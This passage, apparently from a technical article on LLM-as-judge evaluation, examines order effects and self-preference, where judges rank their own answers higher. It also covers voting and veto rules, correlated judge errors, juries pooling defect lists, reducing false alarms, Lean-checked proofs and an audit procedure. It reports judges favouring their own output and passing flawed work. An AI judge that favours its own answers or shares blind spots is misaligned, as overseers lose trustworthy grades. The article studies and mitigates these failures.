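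(0.70 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.50

This removes the unfair advantage but doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable. A verdict that flips when the order is reversed is best treated as undecided. Stephan and colleagues, who used both orders throughout, mention earlier work that interprets such flips as a sign of model uncertainty.

Trying every order quickly becomes impractical, since eight answers can be arranged in 40,320 ways. Ansari and colleagues instead shuffled the answers separately for each judge and question, estimated how much each position shifted an answer's rank, and subtracted that amount.

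Order also matters within a single explanation, where swapping doesn't help. The irrelevant sentences cut GPT-4o's pass rate to 18% when they came at the start of the reasoning, but only to 39% when they came at the end. Tu and colleagues compare this to a human reader who distrusts a whole argument after an early error. Such distrust can be sensible when later steps depend on the error, but nothing depended on these sentences.

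### Self-preference

A judge may rank its own answer first because it is the best one, so a high win rate doesn't prove self-preference. Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions that practising American doctors had submitted to a medical search service, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. For each answer:

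rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from its own judge

The ranks in the table, where 1 is best, follow from the paper's win rates and rank biases. The last column shows how much higher or lower the judge scored its own answers than the other judges did, in points out of 5.

| Model | Rank from its own judge | Rank from the others | Rank bias | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
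| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answer first, but the other judges also put Opus's answers near the top. GPT-5.6 Sol moved its own answers up by almost three places.

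GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did because it was a strict grader, but it still ranked them above 94% of the competing ones. A study that recorded only scores would have missed this preference for its own answers.

However, a judge that shows rank bias isn't necessarily wrong. A model's standards for a good medical answer probably affect both what it writes and how it ranks answers. If GPT-5.6 Sol's standards were closer to doctors' than those of the other seven models, its ranking could be correct. Only expert rankings could show whether it is, and the physicians' review was unfinished when Ansari and colleagues published their results.

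Hiding the solver's name did not reduce the bias. On 200 of the questions, the average bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. The judges apparently responded to something in the answers themselves, perhaps a familiar style or a preferred kind of evidence.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story requirements. Models had selected each set from a shared list, so the sets did not reflect any model's writing style. When the source was hidden, the judges slightly favored other models' selections over their own. Labeling a set "self" raised its score and labeling it "other" lowered it, even when the label was false.

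The blind results are compatible if self-preference comes mainly from style, which was absent from the story task. The results for labels are harder to reconcile. A model may not reliably connect a product name like "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself, whereas the label "self" is unambiguous. Hiding the source is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort, but a developer shouldn't expect it to remove a preference for familiar writing.

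Other studies disagree about how much judges favour their own or their family's output, and even about whether they favour it. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often judges preferred the output of smaller models from their own family with how often other judges did. Gemma preferred its family's output 3.8 percentage points more often than other judges did and Llama 2.6 points more often, but Qwen preferred its family's output 2.8 points less often. Among the studies described earlier, Philipp and colleagues' medical judges mostly favoured their own answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own proofs in ProofBench, but Rouillard and colleagues' jury showed no clear self-preference.

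A rubric doesn't explain the difference. When Ansari and colleagues removed their five criteria and asked only for a ranking, the average bias was 1.26 places, about the same as before. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found the bias in judges that worked from rubrics. On coding tasks, the bias remained even among the most predictable outputs, so a preference for predictable text, which earlier researchers had suggested as the cause, doesn't fully explain it. The bias was especially strong for outputs the judge identified as its own.

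Some of the conflict probably comes from mistaking poor judgment for self-preference. A model that gets a hard question wrong will tend to accept its own wrong answer because it judges that answer correct, and it may accept the same answer from any other source. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a baseline that uses questions both the judge and a similarly capable model got wrong, and compares how often the judge prefers each model's wrong answer to a better one. If the judge prefers its own wrong answer on 40 of 100 questions and the other model's on 35, a test without this baseline would report 40 cases of self-preference, but only the 5-point difference is specific to the judge's own work.

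## Ways to reduce judge error

Swapping the order of two explanations and removing their formatting each address one known bias. A developer can also run a judge several times or add other judges, which may help even when nobody knows what causes the mistakes. Repeated runs help when a judge misses a false step in one run but finds it in another. If the judge misses the step every time, only a different judge can help, and adding more judges won't help if every available one misses it.

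### What voting can and cannot remove

Suppose each of three judges passes 40% of unsound explanations and fails 10% of sound ones. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority passes an unsound explanation is:

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.35

If three judges each pass a flawed explanation 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all three pass it is 0.4³, or about 6%. But if the judges always make the same mistakes, the chance of passing it remains 40% under any voting rule.

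| Rule | Leniency, independent errors | Harshness, independent errors | Leniency, identical errors | Harshness, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 35% | 3% | 40% | 10% |
| Pass only if all three pass | 6% | 27% | 40% | 10% |
| Fail only if all three fail | 78% | 0.1% | 40% | 10% |

The strictest rule catches nearly all unsound explanations but fails more than a quarter of the sound ones. A majority vote makes the judges much less harsh. It makes them only slightly less lenient, because the share of unsound explanations each judge passes, 40%, is close to one half. If that share is above one half, a majority vote increases leniency. For example, three independent judges that each pass 75% of unsound explanations would pass 84% by majority.

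A majority vote over repeated runs of one judge doesn't correct an error that the judge makes in most runs. If the judge passes a particular flawed proof in nine runs out of ten, a majority of five runs will pass it 99% of the time. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that a majority of N independent runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), or about 1% for 83 runs, if the checker is right clearly more often than wrong on every item. The paper adds that a learned judge needs separate evidence that it meets this condition, because agreement between its runs doesn't show that it does.

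Real judges fall between the two extremes in the table. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges on a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges by the earlier formula for the effective number of judges. Hossain and colleagues also tested ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not remove the shared errors.

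If every judge is wrong about an item, no voting rule can correct the result. Agreement between judges also doesn't show whether they are responding to quality or to a superficial feature such as length. *VoirDire* (2026) therefore changes superficial features of a text, observes how the judges' scores move, and weights the judges so that the combined score depends less on those features. Compared with other ways of combining judges, this reduced the mean absolute error by up to 26.8% and raised accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points. The method can only reduce the influence of features that someone thought to change.

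### Why a majority of lenient judges stays lenient

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied a panel of judges, most of which had leniency rates well above one half. Fourteen models each wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then all 14 judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because it was wrong or referred to code that didn't exist.

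Most of the judges classified more than 96% of the valid feedback correctly, but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their harshness was therefore below 4% and their leniency above 75%, close to the error rates of the invented judge of 100 explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly labelled the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also wrongly labelled 16% of the valid feedback as invalid, more than any other judge.

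A majority vote caught only 19% of the invalid feedback, because most judges accepted most of it. The judges also tended to miss the same items. If each had independently accepted 75% of the invalid feedback, about 2% would have been accepted by all 14, but the actual figure was 26%.

Verdicts were also missing in 9.7% of cases, because a judge's reply was incomplete or didn't match the feedback it was supposed to grade. Feedback needed eight "valid" votes to pass, so every missing vote counted against it. After the researchers repaired most of these replies, the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback fell from 14.8 percentage points to 4.8.

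Jain and colleagues replaced the majority vote with a minority veto, which fails a piece of feedback if at least four judges call it invalid. This rule counts only explicit objections, so missing votes hardly matter. The veto caught 31% of the invalid feedback and passed 95.5% of the valid feedback, and its largest error was 2.8 points. Letting a single judge veto would have caught about 74% of the invalid feedback, but it could have failed up to 42% of the valid feedback, because the 14 judges unanimously recognised only 58% of it as valid.

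The veto still estimates the overall share of valid feedback well because its errors nearly cancel out. Out of 100 pieces of feedback, it passes about five invalid ones and fails about four valid ones, so the pass rate is only about one percentage point too high. The veto is therefore useful for comparing the models that write feedback, but if it were used to filter feedback, students would still see most of the bad advice.

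The researchers also fitted a regression based on the pass-rate formula from the example of 100 explanations. Each of the 14 writers has an unknown share of valid feedback, and each of the 14 judges has two unknown error rates, for 42 unknowns in total. The regression finds the values that best fit the 196 observed pass rates, one for each pair of writer and judge, and penalizes departures from any available human labels. Without labels, the error was 15.8 points, because a high pass rate can come from either a good writer or a lenient judge. Labels for one writer made the regression about as accurate as the veto, and labels for five reduced its error to 1.2 points.

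Jain and colleagues call the regression twice as good as the veto, but the comparison is rough. They calibrated the regression on five of the six labelled writers and tested it on the remaining one each time, so its 1.2 is an average of single errors, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six. The veto also had an advantage, because the researchers chose its threshold using the same labels. Like other corrections of a pass rate, the regression doesn't identify which pieces of feedback are invalid.

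### Pooling objections to a long solution

A judge can also miss an error because it has a lot to read. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used several jurors to look for false steps in long solutions. Each juror first works alone and lists the defects it finds, with the step numbers, the severity and a quotation as evidence. In one version, a model that can see the solution then checks and merges the lists. In the other, the jurors debate the defects, and a moderator decides who speaks next and writes up the consensus. The moderator sees only the jurors' findings and arguments, not the problem or the solution.

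The juries were tested on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 competition-problem solutions in which people had marked the false steps. The scores are balanced F1, which here combines the share of false steps a judge flags with the share of correct steps it does not flag.

| Jury | Best single juror | Merged lists | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and four other strong models | 83.9 | 83.2 | 84.4 |
| The same without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
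| Five large open-weight models | 69.4 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| Five smaller open-weight models | 65.4 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b three times | 69.3 | 80.3 | 82.3 |

Much of what a single run missed must have been random, because using three runs of the same model instead of one gained 13 points. A jury that included GPT-5.4 was hardly better than GPT-5.4 alone.

The method of combining the jurors' findings mattered a great deal. A majority vote on each step scored 9 to 26 points lower than debate, because the jurors rarely cited exactly the same step. Simply adding all their lists together achieved most of the gain, and it beat debate in two of six juries. So the benefit came mainly from pooling what different runs had found, and the debate itself added little to the score. (It may still produce a clearer report, which the score doesn't measure.)

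Debate among a jury of three gpt-oss-120b runs cost $12.35 for all 200 solutions, compared with $79.13 for one run of Claude Opus 4.6, which scored only 73.7. The comparison is tilted in the jury's favour because Opus read each solution once. The jury's lead was also much smaller on DeltaBench, which has long traces in several fields, at 61.5 against 58.4.

Wang and colleagues checked indirectly whether the descriptions of the defects were informative. The jury examined 1,920 attempts by another model at problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. It flagged 372 of the 384 attempts with wrong answers, but also 505 of the 1,536 with right ones. Some of those 505 may contain real mistakes that didn't affect the answer. The model then retried the flagged problems. It got 76.2% right with the descriptions and severity ratings, and 71.2% with only the step numbers. The descriptions were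 therefore of some use, but they could have helped without always being accurate.

### When false alarms are the problem

Pooling objections is a bad strategy when nearly all the work is sound. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 outputs are faulty, and a judge flags all of them but also flags 1% of the sound ones. It will flag about 1,100 outputs, 999 of which are sound.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI products used by millions of teachers. The company's LLM judges check for 21 kinds of failure, such as factual errors, excessive praise or mishandling a student in crisis. Over six months, they reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second LLM judge disagreed with 94% of these reports.

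The company made three changes to its judges. First, it ran most of them three to five times and flagged an output only if every run failed it. Judging stopped once a run passed the output, so most outputs needed only about one run. Second, it chose a model for each kind of failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made most of the judgments about tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 made most of those about structure and mathematics. Third, it made many of the rubrics more lenient, for example by requiring a failure to be unambiguous or to affect the whole response. Under the old rubric for excessive praise, a response could fail for three phrases of praise close together, even if the praise was deserved.

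On 2,482 artificial test cases, total flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43. This raised precision, the share of flags that are correct, from 0.6% to 49%. The judges also caught all 570 cases that the team had written to contain an obvious, severe failure.

The improvement is too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The team reviewed the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand, and measured the result on the same cases it had used to adjust the judges. It also made the three changes together, so the totals don't show which helped most.

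The judge of reading level improved from flagging 11.3% of cases to flagging none, and repetition can't explain this because the judge still ran only once. Requiring unanimous failure can't explain the rise in correct flags, because that rule can only remove flags, so the rise must come from the new models, the new rubrics or the different review methods.

MagicSchool was trying to reduce false alarms, and its remedy would worsen the opposite problem, the leniency that Jain and colleagues found. If a judge has a 60% chance of spotting a subtle flaw in any one run, three independent runs will all spot it only 22% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this because their system only helps staff improve the products, while other safeguards protect students directly. They tested the new judges on severe failures but not on borderline ones. Someone checking proofs or treatment plans would usually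 need the opposite rule, where one objection is enough to stop an explanation or send it to an expert.

### Longer reasoning

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen 3 models with and without written reasoning before the verdict. The judges chose the better of two responses in RewardBench, a test set for this purpose, and saw each pair in both orders. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. The last column gives the amount of computation relative to the basic judge.

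| Method | Reasoning tasks | Difficult chat | Safety | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic judge | 77.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 1 |
| Three runs combined | 77.8 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 3 |
| Seven worked examples | 79.2 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 8.2 |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 1.4 |
| Rubric | 78.5 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 1.3 |
| Written reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 1.8 |

Combining three runs hardly helped, so the basic judge must have been making mostly the same mistakes each time. Having the judge write out its reasoning removed many of those mistakes and took less computation than three runs. It also made the judge harder to mislead with padding. When another model lengthened the worse response, the judge's verdicts were consistent 83% of the time, compared with 74% without reasoning.

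For safety, however, a rubric helped more than reasoning did. This makes sense because the answer depends on a policy that the judge can't work out by reasoning. Reasoning raised the smallest model's accuracy on reasoning tasks from 52% to 70%, but it made little difference on difficult chat and on safety, where that model stayed below 50%.

These results are for small models from 2025, and they compare some reasoning with none. Further reasoning may add very little. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), setting the judges to high effort changed each judge's overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point. On all seven sets that used graded scores, the judges still agreed with each other more than with the correct labels. This could mean that the judges shared most of their remaining errors, or that the labels were unreliable.

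### Smaller pieces and tools

A judge can also grade an explanation in parts. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes a method that checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as a check finds an error. These three rounds require at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, and fewer when an obvious error ends the process early. The later rounds direct the judge's attention to details.

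Rejecting a proof when any check reports an error again makes the judge harsher. If each check wrongly reports an error in 2% of sound proofs, and these mistakes are independent, seven checks will reject 1 − 0.98⁷ ≈ 13% of sound proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* accepts a proof only if every run accepts it, and reports that more runs can find more errors but also raise more false alarms. Adding grading stages doesn't always help either, since staged grading improved only the weaker judges in ProofBench.

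Tools can provide evidence that the judge lacks. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the judge writes and runs code to test a program or a mathematical answer, then considers the results when choosing between two responses. The output of a calculation isn't biased toward confident prose, as a second opinion from a similar model would be.

But the tool has to test the right claim. In that study, the instruction for mathematics is to run code to check whether the *answer* is correct. In the geometry problem with the reflections, such code would confirm the starting point (−7, −1) and give the judge no reason to reject the faulty method. A tool that checks the steps, like the program Prover9 in the LogicGraph study, is more useful for grading an explanation.

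Many explanations contain little that a tool can check. A calculator can show that a TSH of 33.03 is above the normal range, and a database can list drugs that reduce the absorption of thyroid tablets, but neither can establish whether the patient has been taking the tablets.

### Machine-checked proof

Judges can make the fullest use of tools in mathematics. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, a small program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. This removes the need to judge whether the steps are valid, and the style of the proof doesn't affect the result. Somebody still has to decide whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

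Changing the order of two phrases can make a true statement false, as when "every person has a mother" becomes "there is a mother whom every person has." *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites a case like this from Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres. The statement limited the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r to π/√18 + c/r, but it allowed the constant c to be different for each packing, while the intended result needs one constant for all of them. A proof checker would not flag the error, because both versions are well-formed mathematical statements.

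Kallel and El Louadi measured the files for ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. Lean checks the proofs, which take up 20.6 MB, so a person only has to check the statements, which take up 55.6 KB, less than 0.3% of the total. The statements are still difficult to check because they include 218 definitions written specially for them instead of taken from Lean's shared library. According to the project's own records, AI agents did the reviewing.

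One of these results, a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes, led to a public dispute. A critic argued that the groups in the proof lack a property that the conjecture requires. Kallel and El Louadi take no side and treat the dispute as evidence that a machine-checked proof may not settle a question. But by their own account, the formal statement includes this property and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean's check settles the critic's point, and only a mistake in some other definition could undermine the result.

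They also argue that no machine can check, even in principle, whether a formal statement matches an informal question. A formal check would need a formal version of the question, and somebody would then have to check that version too. This argument is convincing for programs like Lean, but it doesn't rule out an LLM judge, which can compare a formal statement with ordinary prose as fallibly as a human reader does.

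*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of 200 research problems, grades solutions with two independent Lean checkers, so no LLM judge decides whether a proof is correct. AI agents did review the formal statements, one comparing each statement to its source and another looking for flaws in its meaning. They found no serious problems in the final versions and minor ones in 61. The researchers also confirmed that Lean's automatic methods could neither prove nor refute any statement, which helps to exclude problems made trivial by a wording mistake. FrontierMath: Open Problems and OEIS Open also accept only answers that a machine can check.

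Many new results still have no machine-checked proof. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, and about 45% came with code for a proof checker, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026). Somebody has to read the remaining manuscripts, roughly 400, to assess their steps. In medicine and law, where explanations depend on evidence and interpretation, Lean can't replace a judge at all.

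### Auditing a judge in a technical field

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarizes guidance on auditing LLM judges that Google published in October 2026. The guidance says developers should run the judge repeatedly on the same output to measure its stability. They should also compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using measures that correct for chance. Finally, they should use several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by running at least two models on the same output. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* adds that the majority verdict of three or more experts should serve as the correct label.

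This is a good basis, but two parts need strengthening. A chance-corrected measure such as kappa changes with the share of explanations that are sound, so an audit should also report the judge's leniency and harshness. Google also suggests that agreement between models can help detect a decline in quality without immediate human review. Disagreement between two judges is a useful warning, but they may agree only because they share an error.

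An audit for proofs, diagnoses or legal arguments could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the exact model version, prompt, rubric and reference material, and decide how to count missing verdicts. Run the judge several times on the same explanations to see how often its verdict changes.
2. Have at least two experts independently grade a random sample of explanations from every solver. They should name the errors as well as give verdicts, and a third expert should settle disagreements.
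3. Add explanations with known flaws. If 7.5% of explanations are unsound, a random sample of 200 contains only about 15 unsound ones, and a leniency rate of 75% would have a margin of error of 22 points. With 100 flawed explanations, the margin is about 8 points. Keep this set separate from the random sample, which is needed to estimate how common flaws are.
4. Make controlled changes to some explanations and grade them again, as in the table below.
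5. Choose a voting rule according to which error does more harm, and test it on explanations that played no part in the choice.
6. Repeat a fixed set of tests whenever the model or prompt changes. At MagicSchool, an upgrade to the judge model lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day, although the products had not become worse.

| Change to the explanation or prompt | Correct response |
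|---|---|
| Pad the text, remove decorative formatting or change the author's name | Same verdict on correctness |
| Replace a valid step with a plausible false one, but keep the conclusion | Fail, and name the new error |
| Change a fact in the patient's file so that it contradicts the explanation | Fail, and cite the file |
| Delete a necessary case, warning or legal exception | Lower score for completeness |
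| Replace the method with a different valid one | Full marks, unless the task requires a particular method |
| Change the marks for one criterion | Scores change only where that criterion matters |

An expert should check the altered explanations before they are used to test the judge, because a change that looks harmless may affect the meaning. The flaws should also resemble those that solvers produce. A judge that catches a miscopied blood test result may still miss that a treatment plan doesn't include asking the patient about skipped tablets.

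Once the judge is in use, an expert should decide when repeated runs or different judges disagree, when an explanation uses a method that the reference doesn't cover, or when the case involves a type of error that the judge often missed in the audit. An expert should also decide when a correct verdict requires information that isn't in the prompt. If wrongly passing an explanation could injure a patient or lose a court case, an expert should decide even when every judge agrees.

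Experts also need to check a random sample of the explanations that every judge passed, because judges that make the same error won't disagree. If experts check 60 of these explanations and find no flaw, up to about 5% of all the explanations that passed unanimously could still be flawed.
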